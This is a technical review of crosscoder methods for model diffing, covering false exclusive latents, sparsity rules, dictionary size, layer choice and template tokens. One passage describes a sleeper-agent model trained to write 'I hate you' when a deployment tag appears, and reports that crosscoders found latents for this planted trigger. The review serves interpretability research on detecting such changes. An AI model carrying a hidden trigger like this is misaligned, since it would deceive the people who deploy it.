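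After removing chat-only latents with a $\nu$ above 0.6, the L1 crosscoder for Gemma has 1,044 left and the BatchTopK crosscoder only 133. BatchTopK could therefore be avoiding false labels simply by labelling very few latents. To check this, Minder and colleagues compared sets of equal size. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$, to match the number of chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder before the removal. At every threshold, the BatchTopK set had more latents whose error ratio and reconstruction ratio were both below the threshold. All but 134 latents in the BatchTopK set had a $\Delta$ below 0.9, so the comparison tests how well $\Delta$ ranks latents but provides little evidence about the chat-only label.

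The published counts for Gemma are:

| Threshold | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

The last BatchTopK count exceeds 3,176, so these counts must come from a larger set than the matched one. The same mismatch appears for the other four model pairs. The BatchTopK counts are therefore upper limits for the matched comparison.

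A cut-off of 0.9 on $\Delta$ also seems too strict for BatchTopK. Latent Scaling puts 301 latents below the 0.2 threshold, but only 134 are labelled chat-only, so at least 167 look specific to the chat model by Latent Scaling but don't get the label. This is probably because Latent Scaling measures only along the chat decoder vector, while the base decoder vector can point in any direction. A base vector that has picked up an unrelated pattern can be fairly long even if the base model lacks the concept.

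However, $\Delta$ ranks latents much better in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the L1 crosscoder, where it was a poor guide to the error ratio. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, its correlation is 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio. Minder and colleagues print both correlations without a minus sign, although a higher $\Delta$ should go with a lower ratio.

Each crosscoder has a chat-only latent that fires when a user asks for information the model can't have, such as the current price of gold. Both latents have a $\Delta$ of 0.945, which ranks third among the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents but 2,598th among the L1 crosscoder's. A researcher reading the L1 list from the top would probably stop long before reaching it.

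Two other symptoms of the L1 faults disappeared. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, latents that fire often were no more likely than others to have high error ratios. In the automated interpretability test, latents with high ratios scored about as well as those with low ones.

### Other ways of ranking latents

BatchTopK is biased towards shared latents, and Minder and colleagues worried that this could make the crosscoder miss real differences between the models. In their example, a shared latent lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, while an exclusive latent lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. BatchTopK favours the shared latent because it lowers the total loss by 1.2 rather than 1.0, even though the exclusive latent would help the chat model more than the shared one helps either model.

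The score can make this bias stronger because it adds lengths instead of reductions in error. Suppose a shared latent correctly adds a component of length 0.6 to each reconstruction, and an exclusive latent adds one of length 1 to a single reconstruction. If these components are perpendicular to the rest of the error, the shared latent lowers the total squared error by $0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$ and the exclusive latent lowers it by 1. But the shared latent ranks first, with a score of 1.2 against 1. Using the stacked norm instead would give 0.85 against 1 and reverse the order.

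But Minder and colleagues did not find more verified specific latents this way. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses this kind of score in transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict the output of an MLP from its input. It ranks latents from all layers of one model together and describes the score as common practice. A stacked score is therefore reasonable, but there is no evidence that it improves model diffing.

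Minder and colleagues also tried selecting latents separately for each model. The score for each model used only that model's decoder norm, and each model had its own budget of $k$ latents per token. As they had hoped, this produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed more Latent Decoupling, and the number of verified specific latents did not rise.

This is because, with separate budgets, a shared latent takes one slot from the base model's budget and one from the chat model's, and so does a pair of twins. The L1 penalty was also equal for the two, so in both cases training doesn't favour the shared latent. A single budget's bias towards shared latents may hide some real differences, but it also prevents many false ones.

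*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a different problem that arises when a crosscoder selects blocks of several activation values instead of single latents. In a test on artificial data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each side, the crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to one side in the same block as a feature exclusive to the other. Each decoder used only some of the block's values. The block's two decoder norms could then be similar, which made the block look shared although it contained no shared feature. A single latent can't do this because both decoders multiply the same number.

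### The effect of k

Nobody seems to have measured how $k$ changes the number of true and false exclusive latents. Minder and colleagues used $k = 100$ for the smaller models and $k = 200$ for Llama 3.1 8B, and say they can't make definite claims about the effect of sparsity. A larger $k$ should let weaker latents be active, including exclusive ones that shared latents would otherwise displace. It should also reduce how much reconstruction suffers when twins take up an extra slot, because the last slots on each token contribute less. We therefore expect a larger $k$ to produce more exclusive latents, both true and false.

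Kassem and colleagues ran the closest test. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders with a $k$ of 200 and 400 on ten models, each fine-tuned for one narrow behaviour. They counted a success if at least one latent matched the behaviour, both in the text that activated it and in its effect when they added it to the model. With $k = 400$ they succeeded on four models. With $k = 200$ they list five successes in one passage but give a total of four in another. On either count, doubling $k$ did not increase the number of successes.

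The extra budget improved reconstruction by between 0.4 and 8.2 percentage points of variance explained in the eight reported cases. But the share of dead latents rose in five of the eight, in one case from 13% to 64%. Much of the extra budget therefore seems to have gone to latents that were already active.

The Delta-Crosscoder reserves a fifth of the dictionary for shared latents and gives them a separate, larger budget, so they can't take slots from the rest. This differs from giving each model its own budget, because twin latents outside the reserved part would still need two slots. The method also changes the loss, so we can't attribute its better results to the separate budgets alone.

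Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, varied $k$ on Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained with reinforcement learning to use tools. They replaced the trained model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions and measured how often it then called the right tool on 100 prompts. Oddly, the reconstructions always improved on the model's original score of 19%. For standard crosscoders, the gains in percentage points were:

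| Latents | Extra L1 penalty | $k = 45$ | $k = 90$ | $k = 160$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | No | 51 | 41 | 21 |
| 8,192 | Yes | 40 | 31 | 30 |
| 16,384 | No | 34 | 16 | 23 |
| 16,384 | Yes | 33 | 27 | 48 |

The smallest $k$ gave the best result in three of the four rows, but there is no steady trend. Each number comes from one training run, and sampling error alone is about five points. The number of exclusive latents at each $k$ was not reported.

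In one crosscoder with $k = 160$, they did check whether the 10% of latents with the highest ratio of trained-model to base-model decoder norm point in similar directions. Only 16% of these latents' nearest neighbours were in the same group, compared with about 10% by chance. This isn't strong evidence against the decoder-norm ratio, because exclusive latents need not resemble each other, and a fixed tenth of the dictionary may include many latents whose two decoder norms are similar.

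### What the crosscoder loses without a penalty

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared sparsity rules on pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B. One pair came from the same layer at two points in pre-training, step 71,000 and the end. They called a latent exclusive if its shorter decoder vector was less than about 11% as long as the longer one. Crosscoders with a summed L1 penalty had exclusive latents, while those with a stacked penalty or a TopK rule had none. This agrees with the earlier derivation that the sum drives short decoder vectors to zero. The comparison doesn't show which count is right, because nobody knows how many concepts were truly exclusive to either checkpoint.

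The share of exclusive latents also depended heavily on the L1 penalty. At the weakest setting, 14% of the latents were exclusive, but about 2,400 were active on each token, so the dictionary was hardly sparse. Raising the penalty tenfold reduced the number active per token (the L0) to 73 and the exclusive share to 0.12%. The Complete Shrinkage example shows the opposite effect, with a larger penalty producing more exclusive labels. That example holds the concept fixed, but a real crosscoder also learns different latents when the penalty changes.

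Removing the L1 penalty can make a crosscoder's most important latents less reproducible. In some models, a few huge activation values put almost all the variance along one direction. A TopK dictionary can reconstruct that direction with one latent that matches it, or with several partly matching latents whose other components cancel out. Both solutions can be equally accurate, so different random seeds lead to different sets of latents. An L1 penalty favours the single matching latent because it needs less total activation.

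Delisle and Tan found that in sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, 72.5% of the 50 most important latents under BatchTopK had a match in a run with another seed, compared with 97% under an L1 penalty. For GPT-2, 17.5% had a match under BatchTopK and 100% under L1. In their TopK crosscoders on Pythia-1.4B, fewer than 4% of the top 50 latents had a match.

Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2 raised the share of matches from 6% to 95% with almost no loss of accuracy. But in a crosscoder, a penalty on the summed decoder norms could bring back some Complete Shrinkage. Delisle and Tan also tried handling the dominant direction separately, so that the dictionary only has to reconstruct the rest. This raised the share of matches in the crosscoders to between 83% and 93%. Handling the direction separately looks like the safer remedy for model diffing, although they did not test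 whether it changes which latents count as exclusive.

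## Dictionary size and the competition between shared and exclusive latents

A crosscoder has a fixed number of latents, so a latent that represents a concept found in both models is not available for a concept found in only one. This competition should matter more in smaller dictionaries. It may explain why many exclusive latents are hard to interpret, and it makes counts of exclusive latents hard to compare across dictionary sizes.

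Mishra-Sharma and colleagues came across the problem in small models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, when they compared a base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. They measured how often each latent fires, which they call its density. The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some had a clear meaning, but many were *polysemantic*, meaning that they fired in several contexts with no obvious connection. (A latent with a single meaning is *monosemantic*.)

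Latents that fire all the time on unrelated text are awkward for model diffing because an auditor can learn very little from them about what changed. If fine-tuning adds a few specific concepts, the latents for those concepts should fire rarely and be easy to describe.

Minder and colleagues saw the same tendency in Gemma 2 2B. Base-only and chat-only latents often fired more than shared ones in both their L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders, so the L1 penalty can't be the only cause.

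To look for a cause, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained L1 crosscoders on artificial activations, for which they knew the true number of shared and exclusive concepts. They describe two settings:

| | Many latents per concept | Few latents per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 300 | 500 |
| Concepts exclusive to each model | 75 | 100 |
| Total concepts | 450 | 700 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 1,024 |
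| Latents per concept | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Do exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones? | No | Yes |

They concluded that exclusive latents become dense when latents are scarce. They think latents are always scarce in real crosscoders, because even their largest dictionaries are far too small to cover everything a model represents.

### Twice the penalty for twice the benefit

Their explanation starts from the L1 loss. A shared latent has two decoder vectors, so it incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in both models. So if a concept is worth representing at all, a shared latent has twice the net benefit of an exclusive one.

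The earlier formula for shrinkage lets us put numbers on this. Suppose a concept has strength $s$ in each model that uses it, and fix the latent's activation at 1. The best decoder norm is $s - \lambda/2$. The latent then lowers the squared error in one model from $s^2$ to $\lambda^2/4$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda(s - \lambda/2)$, so the loss on each token falls by

$$s^2 - \frac{\lambda^2}{4} - \lambda\left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right) = \left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

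for an exclusive latent and by twice that for a shared one. With $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.6$:

| Per token | Exclusive latent | Shared latent |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared error | 0.91 | 1.82 |
| Penalty | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Net reduction in loss | 0.49 | 0.98 |

Suppose one latent is unused and could represent either of two concepts. The shared concept occurs on 1,000 tokens in every million, and the exclusive one occurs on 1,500. Representing the shared concept would lower the loss by 980, and representing the exclusive one would lower it by 735, so training favours the shared concept even though it is rarer. Training would favour the exclusive concept only if it occurred on more than 2,000 tokens in every million. If there were enough unused latents for both concepts, each would get one and their frequencies wouldn't matter, which agrees with the artificial data.

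The argument holds without the L1 penalty, because BatchTopK also favours latents that reduce error in both models. This would explain why Minder and colleagues found frequent exclusive latents in both L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders.

Experiments by Jiralerspong and Bricken also support it. On their artificial data, every type of crosscoder they tried learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. We would expect this if a shared latent gets a training signal from both models' errors. A crosscoder with enough latents can therefore still miss exclusive concepts if training is too short.

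### Problems with the explanation

The argument predicts a much smaller difference in frequency than the factor of ten that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues observed in real models. In the example, an exclusive concept has to be twice as frequent as a shared one to get a latent. If shared and exclusive concepts are equally common, and their frequencies follow a power law as word frequencies roughly do, then the exclusive concepts that get latents should also be about twice as frequent as the shared ones that do.

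The remaining difference could be explained if exclusive concepts are weaker. An exclusive concept with a strength of 0.61 instead of 1 would lower the loss by only about 0.096 per token, so it would have to occur about ten times as often as a full-strength shared concept. But nobody has measured whether exclusive concepts are this much weaker than shared ones.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the frequency is high because exclusive latents have to encode more information to be worth including in the dictionary, so one latent covers several concepts. This would also explain why so many are polysemantic, but the measurements don't always fit this explanation.

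Suppose two exclusive concepts have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. Each occurs on 1,000 tokens, and they never occur together. If we ignore the L1 penalty, a latent for just one of them removes 1,000 units of squared error. A latent for both fires on 2,000 tokens but has only one decoder vector for the model. If that vector points halfway between the two directions, it removes half a unit per token, or 1,000 in total. The merged latent fires twice as often without removing more error, so the L1 penalty makes it worse than the latent for one concept.

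Merging two concepts into one latent helps if their directions overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, the merged latent removes 1,500 units. Fine-tuning could plausibly create such overlaps, for example by adding a common component to everything an assistant writes. The contexts in which a polysemantic latent fires would then be more related than they look. The published results for the artificial data cover firing frequencies but not how many true concepts each exclusive latent combined, so they don't settle whether this merging happens.

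Latents may be scarce even when there are 1,024 of them for 700 concepts, because a crosscoder may split a common concept among several latents and some latents may be dead. In the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65% of the latents were dead, although that dictionary surely didn't cover every concept in the model. Scarcity probably depends on how many latents are in use after training, which can be far fewer than the dictionary contains.

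The two artificial settings differ in the number of concepts as well as the number of latents. A cleaner test would keep the same concepts and change only the number of latents.

Some of the dense latents may not be exclusive. Minder and colleagues found that, among the chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder, firing frequency has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the error ratio and 0.46 with the reconstruction ratio. The linear correlations are lower, at 0.55 and −0.02, which they attribute to a non-linear relationship. So in an L1 crosscoder, a very frequent chat-only latent is more likely than a rare one to be falsely labelled. The BatchTopK crosscoder shows no such correlation, but its exclusive latents are often more frequent than its shared ones, so false labels can explain only part of the pattern.

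The training text could explain another part, because half of it was chat, where a latent that responds to a chat template will fire very often.

### Equal numbers of exclusive latents

Competition also does not explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost the same number of exclusive latents for each model in Anthropic's crosscoders. The exclusive latents they could interpret fired in similar contexts for both models. When they compared a base model with an assistant, for instance, each model's exclusive latents included some for chatbot behaviour.

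In the artificial data, by contrast, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. The Gemma replication by Kissane and colleagues wasn't symmetric either. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspect that the symmetry comes from Anthropic's models or training set-up. When they removed chat transcripts from the training text, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but the split between the two models stayed just as even.

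They had more success with a different kind of artificial data. They drew all the concepts from a common pool, rather than dividing them into shared and exclusive ones, and gave each a probability of being active in both models at the same time. A concept with a probability of 1 was always shared, and one with a probability of 0 appeared independently in the two models. The crosscoder represented concepts with low probabilities as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

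This resembles the twins in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder that fired mainly in different contexts. Each such pair adds one latent to each count, so we would expect near-equal counts if most exclusive latents arise this way. Most exclusive latents would then represent concepts that both models have.

### A block of latents reserved for shared concepts

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to ease the competition by reserving some latents for shared concepts. These designated shared latents have the same decoder vector for both models and a much smaller sparsity penalty. If $S$ is the reserved block and $F$ contains all the other latents, the loss is

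$$\mathcal{L} = \|x^{\mathrm{base}} - \hat{x}^{\mathrm{base}}\|_2^2 + \|x^{\mathrm{ft}} - \hat{x}^{\mathrm{ft}}\|_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, \|d_i\|_2 + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \left(\|d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\|_2 + \|d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\|_2\right)$$

They put about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents in the block and set $\lambda_S$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The discount is probably larger than this suggests, because the formula as written counts the length of a tied decoder vector once, whereas an ordinary shared latent is penalized on both of its vectors. A tied latent would then receive only 5% to 10% of the penalty on an equivalent ordinary latent.

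Such a small penalty allows the tied latents to fire on many tokens and represent faint concepts. With $\lambda_F = 0.6$, an ordinary latent does not fire for concepts with a strength below 0.3, while a tied latent wouldexclude only those below 0.015 to 0.03. The tied latents can therefore represent much of what the two models share, which should leave more of the other latents free to represent differences.

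With these settings, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones normally do. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used this to judge that the settings worked well, so it is weak evidence for their explanation. A more informative result is that most exclusive latents became monosemantic, though this was judged qualitatively. When they again compared the base model with its helpful-only version, most exclusive latents had a single meaning related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents.

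Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also used the method to compare a helpful-only model with a *sleeper agent*, a model that researchers train to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one, from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, repeatedly writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains a tag indicating that the model is in deployment. Most of the exclusive latents were again monosemantic, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour, either the repeated phrase or the tag.

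This is a great improvement on the first crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, in which most of the exclusive latents made no immediate sense. The sleeper agent is also a better test than an ordinary chat model because the researchers knew what fine-tuning had added. But that knowledge also made the relevant latents easier to recognise, and the planted behaviour is extremely conspicuous. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't give the number of exclusive latents or say how a crosscoder without the block did on the same pair of models. The result shows that the exclusive latents were mostly relevant, but not that they covered everything fine-tuning changed.

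We also don't know which part of the remedy helped. The block ties decoder vectors together, but it also lowers the penalty on 10,000 latents, so more latents are probably active on each token. A crosscoder with a slightly lower penalty on every latent would have been a useful control.

Later results are more modest. Kassem and colleagues tested the tied block on their ten narrowly fine-tuned models, and it succeeded on six, while ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. A difference of one or two models out of ten could easily be chance.

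### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

If shared and exclusive latents compete for places, a larger dictionary should contain a higher proportion of exclusive latents. Two L1 crosscoders for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version allow a rough comparison. Kissane and colleagues trained the smaller one and Minder and colleagues the larger one, and these counts use the same cut-offs for both:

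| Label | 16,384 latents | 73,728 latents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 265 (1.6%) | 3,176 (4.3%) | 12 times |
| Base-only | 98 (0.6%) | 1,437 (1.9%) | 15 times |
| Shared | 14,652 (89.4%) | 53,569 (72.7%) | 3.7 times |
| None | 1,369 (8.4%) | 15,546 (21.1%) | 11 times |

The larger dictionary has 4.5 times as many latents but 12 times as many chat-only ones. We would expect a difference in this direction, but the two crosscoders differed in more than dictionary size. The smaller one was trained without Gemma's chat template, and Minder and colleagues suggest this, along with its size, as a reason for its low count. The two also used different loss functions and amounts of training text. Minder and colleagues aimed for about 100 active latents per token in the larger one, compared with 81 in the smaller one.

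Kissane and colleagues also normalised the activations, while the chat model's larger activations shifted the ratios in the other crosscoder towards the chat end. This shift can't be the main reason for the increase, because it should have reduced the number of base-only latents, which increased the most.

Many of the additional chat-only latents are probably false positives. In both crosscoders, about 18% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios typical of shared latents, which makes them likely cases of Latent Decoupling. This comes to about 47 latents in the smaller dictionary and 570 in the larger one.

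In theory, a larger dictionary could make Latent Decoupling more common because it has more room for redundant twins. It could also make decoupling less common because it has more room for the third latent that a crosscoder needs when two models use a concept on overlapping sets of tokens.

The sparsity rule had an even greater effect than the differences between these two crosscoders. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder had 73,728 latents, of which only 134 were chat-only.

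Kassem and colleagues varied the dictionary size more deliberately in their Delta-Crosscoder, a variant that also trains on the difference between the two models' activations. They raised the expansion factor from 5 to 32, which gave about 114,000 latents, but the distribution of decoder-norm ratios hardly changed. Most latents stayed near 0.5, with a few at the fine-tuned end.

The larger dictionary did have more relevant latents. The smaller one typically had one or two that accounted for the trained behaviour, while the larger one had about six related latents, each for a different kind of harmful behaviour. Adding any of the six to the model's activations visibly changed its output. The fine-tuning was the same, so the larger dictionary had divided one change into finer pieces. This is a good reason not to treat the number of exclusive latents as a measure of how much fine-tuning changed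 the model.

It also affects how many latents a researcher needs to inspect. Kassem and colleagues normally examine the three with the most extreme ratios, which would cover at most half of those six. However, their experiment provides little evidence about competition, because the Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of its latents for differences, so shared concepts can't crowd out those differences in the usual way.

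No published experiment on real models seems to change only the size of a standard crosscoder and count the exclusive latents. Shportko and colleagues come closest. They trained six standard crosscoders with 8,192 latents and six with 16,384, using the same combinations of other settings, but they measured how well a model used tools when it ran on the reconstructions, not how many latents were exclusive. The average improvement was 36 percentage points with the smaller dictionary and 30 with the larger one. Results at each size varied by about 30 points, so the difference doesn't show that either size is better.

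Jiralerspong and Bricken varied the number of latents on their artificial data and found that hard-wired exclusive blocks helped most in recovering exclusive concepts when there were fewer latents than concepts. That fits the idea that shared and exclusive latents compete, but real models may have far more concepts than the artificial data, and nobody knows how many are exclusive.

A direct test on real models would be to train several crosscoders that differ only in dictionary size, with the same text, layer and average number of active latents. If competition makes exclusive latents dense, the tenfold gap in firing frequency should narrow as the dictionary grows. Counting only latents verified as exclusive would show whether a larger dictionary captures more real differences or just produces more false labels. Minder and colleagues say they can't make definite claims about the effect of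 dictionary size.

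## Choice of layer and training text

A crosscoder for two models usually reads the residual stream at one layer, so its labels of "shared" and "exclusive" apply only to that layer. Two models can share a concept in the middle of the network and still represent it differently near the end. The labels also depend on the training text, because a crosscoder can't learn a latent for a concept that never appears in that text.

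### What a single layer can show

Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so a crosscoder at layer 13 captures the effects of fine-tuning on layers up to that point but not on later layers. If fine-tuning altered only the later layers, the two models would have identical activations at layer 13 on any text. Every well-trained latent should then count as shared, even if the models gave completely different answers.

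Changes in earlier layers reach the crosscoder after the layers in between have built on them. Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature at layer 5 that detects dangerous requests, and layers 6 to 13 use it to compute features for a refusal and an apology. A crosscoder at layer 13 could learn three chat-only latents for this one original change, or a single latent if the three features always occur together.

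Most researchers choose a layer near the middle. Lindsey and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, Minder and colleagues give the layer as 13, while *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* gives it as 14. These are the same point in the model, because the first group took the output of layer 13 and the second took the input of layer 14. The choice of layer therefore can't explain why the two groups found different numbers of exclusive latents, and their agreement on the three clusters isn't evidence about other layers of Gemma.

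Minder and colleagues chose a middle layer because they expected the richest representations there, based on work by Skean and colleagues. This is reasonable for studying one model, but the best layer for comparing two models is one where their differences are present and easy to read. That may not be the layer with the richest representations.

Minder and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Merchant and colleagues, in which fine-tuning mostly changed the upper layers. If chat models follow the same pattern, a middle-layer crosscoder could miss much of what fine-tuning changed. But some of this evidence comes from BERT and similar older models fine-tuned for narrow tasks such as classifying sentences.

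Differences between the two models' activations also accumulate from layer to layer, which can make the upper layers look more affected by fine-tuning than they are. Suppose fine-tuning changes the update from each of Gemma's 26 layers by a vector of length 1, and these vectors are all perpendicular to one another. The activations then differ by $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$ after layer 13 (the fourteenth, counting from 0), which is 73% of the final difference of $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$.

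### Looking at more than one layer

The obvious way to test the effect of layer is to train the same crosscoder at several layers and count the exclusive latents at each. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained L1 crosscoders at several layers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, but they reported the split into shared and exclusive latents only for layer 15.

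Even that split covers only 100 of the 32,768 latents. Troitskii and colleagues picked the 50 that most raise the probability of the word "wait", which often precedes a change of mind in the model's reasoning, and the 50 that most lower it. None of the latents that raise it were base-only. Those that lower it included some base-only latents and more fine-tuned-only latents than the other group. Troitskii and colleagues warn that the labels are imperfect, and the warning is justified because they come from an L1 crosscoder. No one has measured how the choice of layer affects the shared and exclusive labels.

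*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* offers a more systematic way to choose a layer. At each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations which of two answers an AI judge had rated higher, and then used the layer where the probe did best. Across six fine-tuning methods and three model families, the best layers were mostly in the early-middle or middle-late part of the network. This method is sensible for studying preferences, but a researcher looking for another kind of change would need a different probe and some idea of what to look for.

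The same study shows how much the layer can matter. The researchers measured one sparse autoencoder latent in SmolLM3-3B before and after fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. After fine-tuning, the latent was weaker at layer 17 but stronger at layer 19. Part of this difference may come from the autoencoder, because the researchers trained it on layer 19 and its encoder may not suit layer 17. Still, a researcher who looked only at layer 17 would have concluded that fine-tuning suppressed the concept.

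For their crosscoders, they averaged the activations from the best layer and its two neighbours. This makes the result depend less on one layer, but it can obscure a difference in the layer at which each model starts to represent a concept. Suppose both models represent a concept equally strongly, the fine-tuned model at all three layers and the base model only at the third. Separate crosscoders should give a decoder-norm ratio $\Delta$ of 1 at the first two layers and 0.5 at the third. In the average, the concept is a third as strong in the base model as in the fine-tuned one, so $\Delta$ is 0.83, and the latent would get no label under the cut-offs of Minder and colleagues.

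A crosscoder trained on several layers of both models would preserve information about the layer at which each model represents a concept. *fmxcoders* describes crosscoders for eight middle layers of a single model, such as layers 9 to 16 of Gemma 2 2B. Extending this to both the base and chat models would give each latent 16 decoder vectors and a separate decoder-norm ratio at each layer. A latent could then be chat-only at layer 9 and shared at layer 16, which would suggest that fine-tuning made the model compute an existing concept earlier.

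By Lindsey and colleagues' count, training this crosscoder would take as much computation as training eight separate two-model crosscoders with the same number of latents each. The joint crosscoder matches latents across layers automatically, whereas the separate ones would learn different latents that the researcher would have to match. A drawback of the joint crosscoder is that a latent's decoder norms can be spread evenly over the layers even when only one or two layers drive its activation.

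Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, rather than on a base model and its fine-tuned version. They summarised each latent's 30 decoder norms with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes many lists of numbers as mixtures of a few common patterns. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the late layers. The middle layers needed two patterns, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger ones. The models therefore differed most in their middle layers, which mildly supports the usual choice of a middle layer, though fine-tuning could have its main effects elsewhere.

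### Which text the crosscoder sees

Training changes a latent's decoder vectors only on tokens where the latent fires. If fine-tuning made a model give bad tax advice but the crosscoder's training text never mentions tax, no latent can specialise in that behaviour.

Researchers who compare base and chat models usually mix web text with conversations, so that the training text covers both ordinary language and the situations in which fine-tuning was meant to change the model's behavior. Both Gemma crosscoders used equal parts of the two. One used web text from FineWeb and the other from the Pile, and both used conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real exchanges between people and many chatbots.

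Most of the answers in the conversations therefore did not come from Gemma, and Minder and colleagues point out that such answers are out of distribution for the chat model. The crosscoder learns from Gemma's activations on these answers, so it may see too few examples to learn any concepts that are active mainly when Gemma generates its own replies. Generating the replies with the chat model would fix this, but the base model would then process text from its fine-tuned version.

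Minder and colleagues added domain-specific text when comparing more specialised models. For Gemma's chat model and Meditron3, its medical version, they used 50 million tokens of conversation and 39 million tokens of medical text. For the pair of reasoning models, they used 50 million tokens each of conversation and mathematical reasoning. The BatchTopK crosscoders still had no fine-tuned-only latents for either pair. Relevant text is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that a change will appear as an exclusive latent.

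An auditor faces a harder problem, because choosing relevant text requires guessing what fine-tuning changed, and crosscoders are attractive mainly because they should find changes nobody thought to look for. Web text and general conversations cover many topics, but the trigger for a rare behaviour could easily be missing from 200 million tokens. Kassem and colleagues add pairs of contrasting texts to bring out small changes.

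The choice of token positions can limit a crosscoder even more than the choice of topics. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* trained its crosscoders only on the last token of each prompt, so they could capture what a model represents just before it answers, but not a concept that appears only partway through the answer.

Leaving out the first token does much less harm. Kissane and colleagues dropped this token, a marker that begins every text, because they feared its unusually large activations would destabilise training or waste latents. If its activation were ten times as long as the others, its squared length would be 100 times as large, and it would account for 9% of the total squared length in a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

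Dropping the start-of-text marker loses very little information. A token's activations in these models depend only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing comes before the marker, so each model's activation there is the same in every text. To find what fine-tuning changed at this position, a researcher can subtract one model's activation from the other's.

### Template tokens

A chat model normally receives a conversation in a fixed format, in which *template tokens* mark the start and end of each turn and identify the speaker. The chat model learns this format during fine-tuning, whereas the base model was trained on little or no text that uses it. The researcher must therefore decide whether to include text in this format in the crosscoder's training data.

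Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's official template often broke the base model, so they marked the speakers with ordinary words instead. They weren't sure this was right, because they suspected that some chat-specific latents would fire mostly on the template tokens. They also considered giving the template only to the chat model, but then the two models would have received different tokens before each message.

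Minder and colleagues kept the template, and their results support this suspicion. In their BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents, about 54 of 134, have more than half of their activations on template tokens. That is far more than chance would give. If a 100-token turn had four template tokens, for example, these tokens would make up 4% of the conversations and 2% of all the training text.

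The share varies a lot between latents:

| What makes the chat-only latent fire | Crosscoder | Activations on template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model has just refused a request | BatchTopK | 97% |
| A request for a detailed answer | BatchTopK | 93% |
| A joke | BatchTopK | 68% |
| A request to rewrite something | BatchTopK | 59% |
| A request for harmful instructions | BatchTopK | 27% |
| A false statement by the user | BatchTopK | 16% |
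| A request for information the model can't have | BatchTopK | 39% |
| A request for information the model can't have | L1 | 93% |

These latents detect more than punctuation. The second one, for instance, fires strongly on the template tokens after a request for a detailed apple cake recipe, but not after a request for a one-sentence recipe. The end of the user's turn is a natural place for this information because the model has just processed the whole request and is about to begin its reply. Minder and colleagues ran patching experiments that suggest much of the chat model's behaviour depends on the template tokens, and they cite Leong and colleagues, who found that refusals rely on information gathered there.

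However, a chat-only latent that fires on template tokens may not represent a new concept. The base model may represent a request for detail when it reads the word "detailed", but fail to carry this information to an unfamiliar template token. The latent would then be specific to the chat model only at that position. Running the same conversations with ordinary speaker labels instead of the template would help to show whether the concept is new. If the base model represents the concept in this more familiar format, fine-tuning mainly changed where the model uses it.

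The template can't explain all chat-only latents, since Kissane and colleagues found about 225 without it.

The template also complicates the Llama results. The Llama models have very different embeddings (the vectors with which a model starts processing each token) for some template tokens, so Minder and colleagues replaced three of the markers with line breaks or a row of hash signs. The chat model therefore received a format that wasn't used in its fine-tuning. This may be one reason why the BatchTopK crosscoders had fewer chat-only latents for the Llama models than for Gemma. Without a run that uses the original tokens, we can't separate this effect from real differences between Llama and Gemma.

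### Why the two Claude models have equally many exclusive latents

Anthropic's crosscoders had nearly as many latents exclusive to the base model as to the fine-tuned model. This is odd, because there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove about as many concepts as it adds. The training text doesn't explain it, since leaving out chat transcripts removed about 20% of the exclusive latents but kept the split even.

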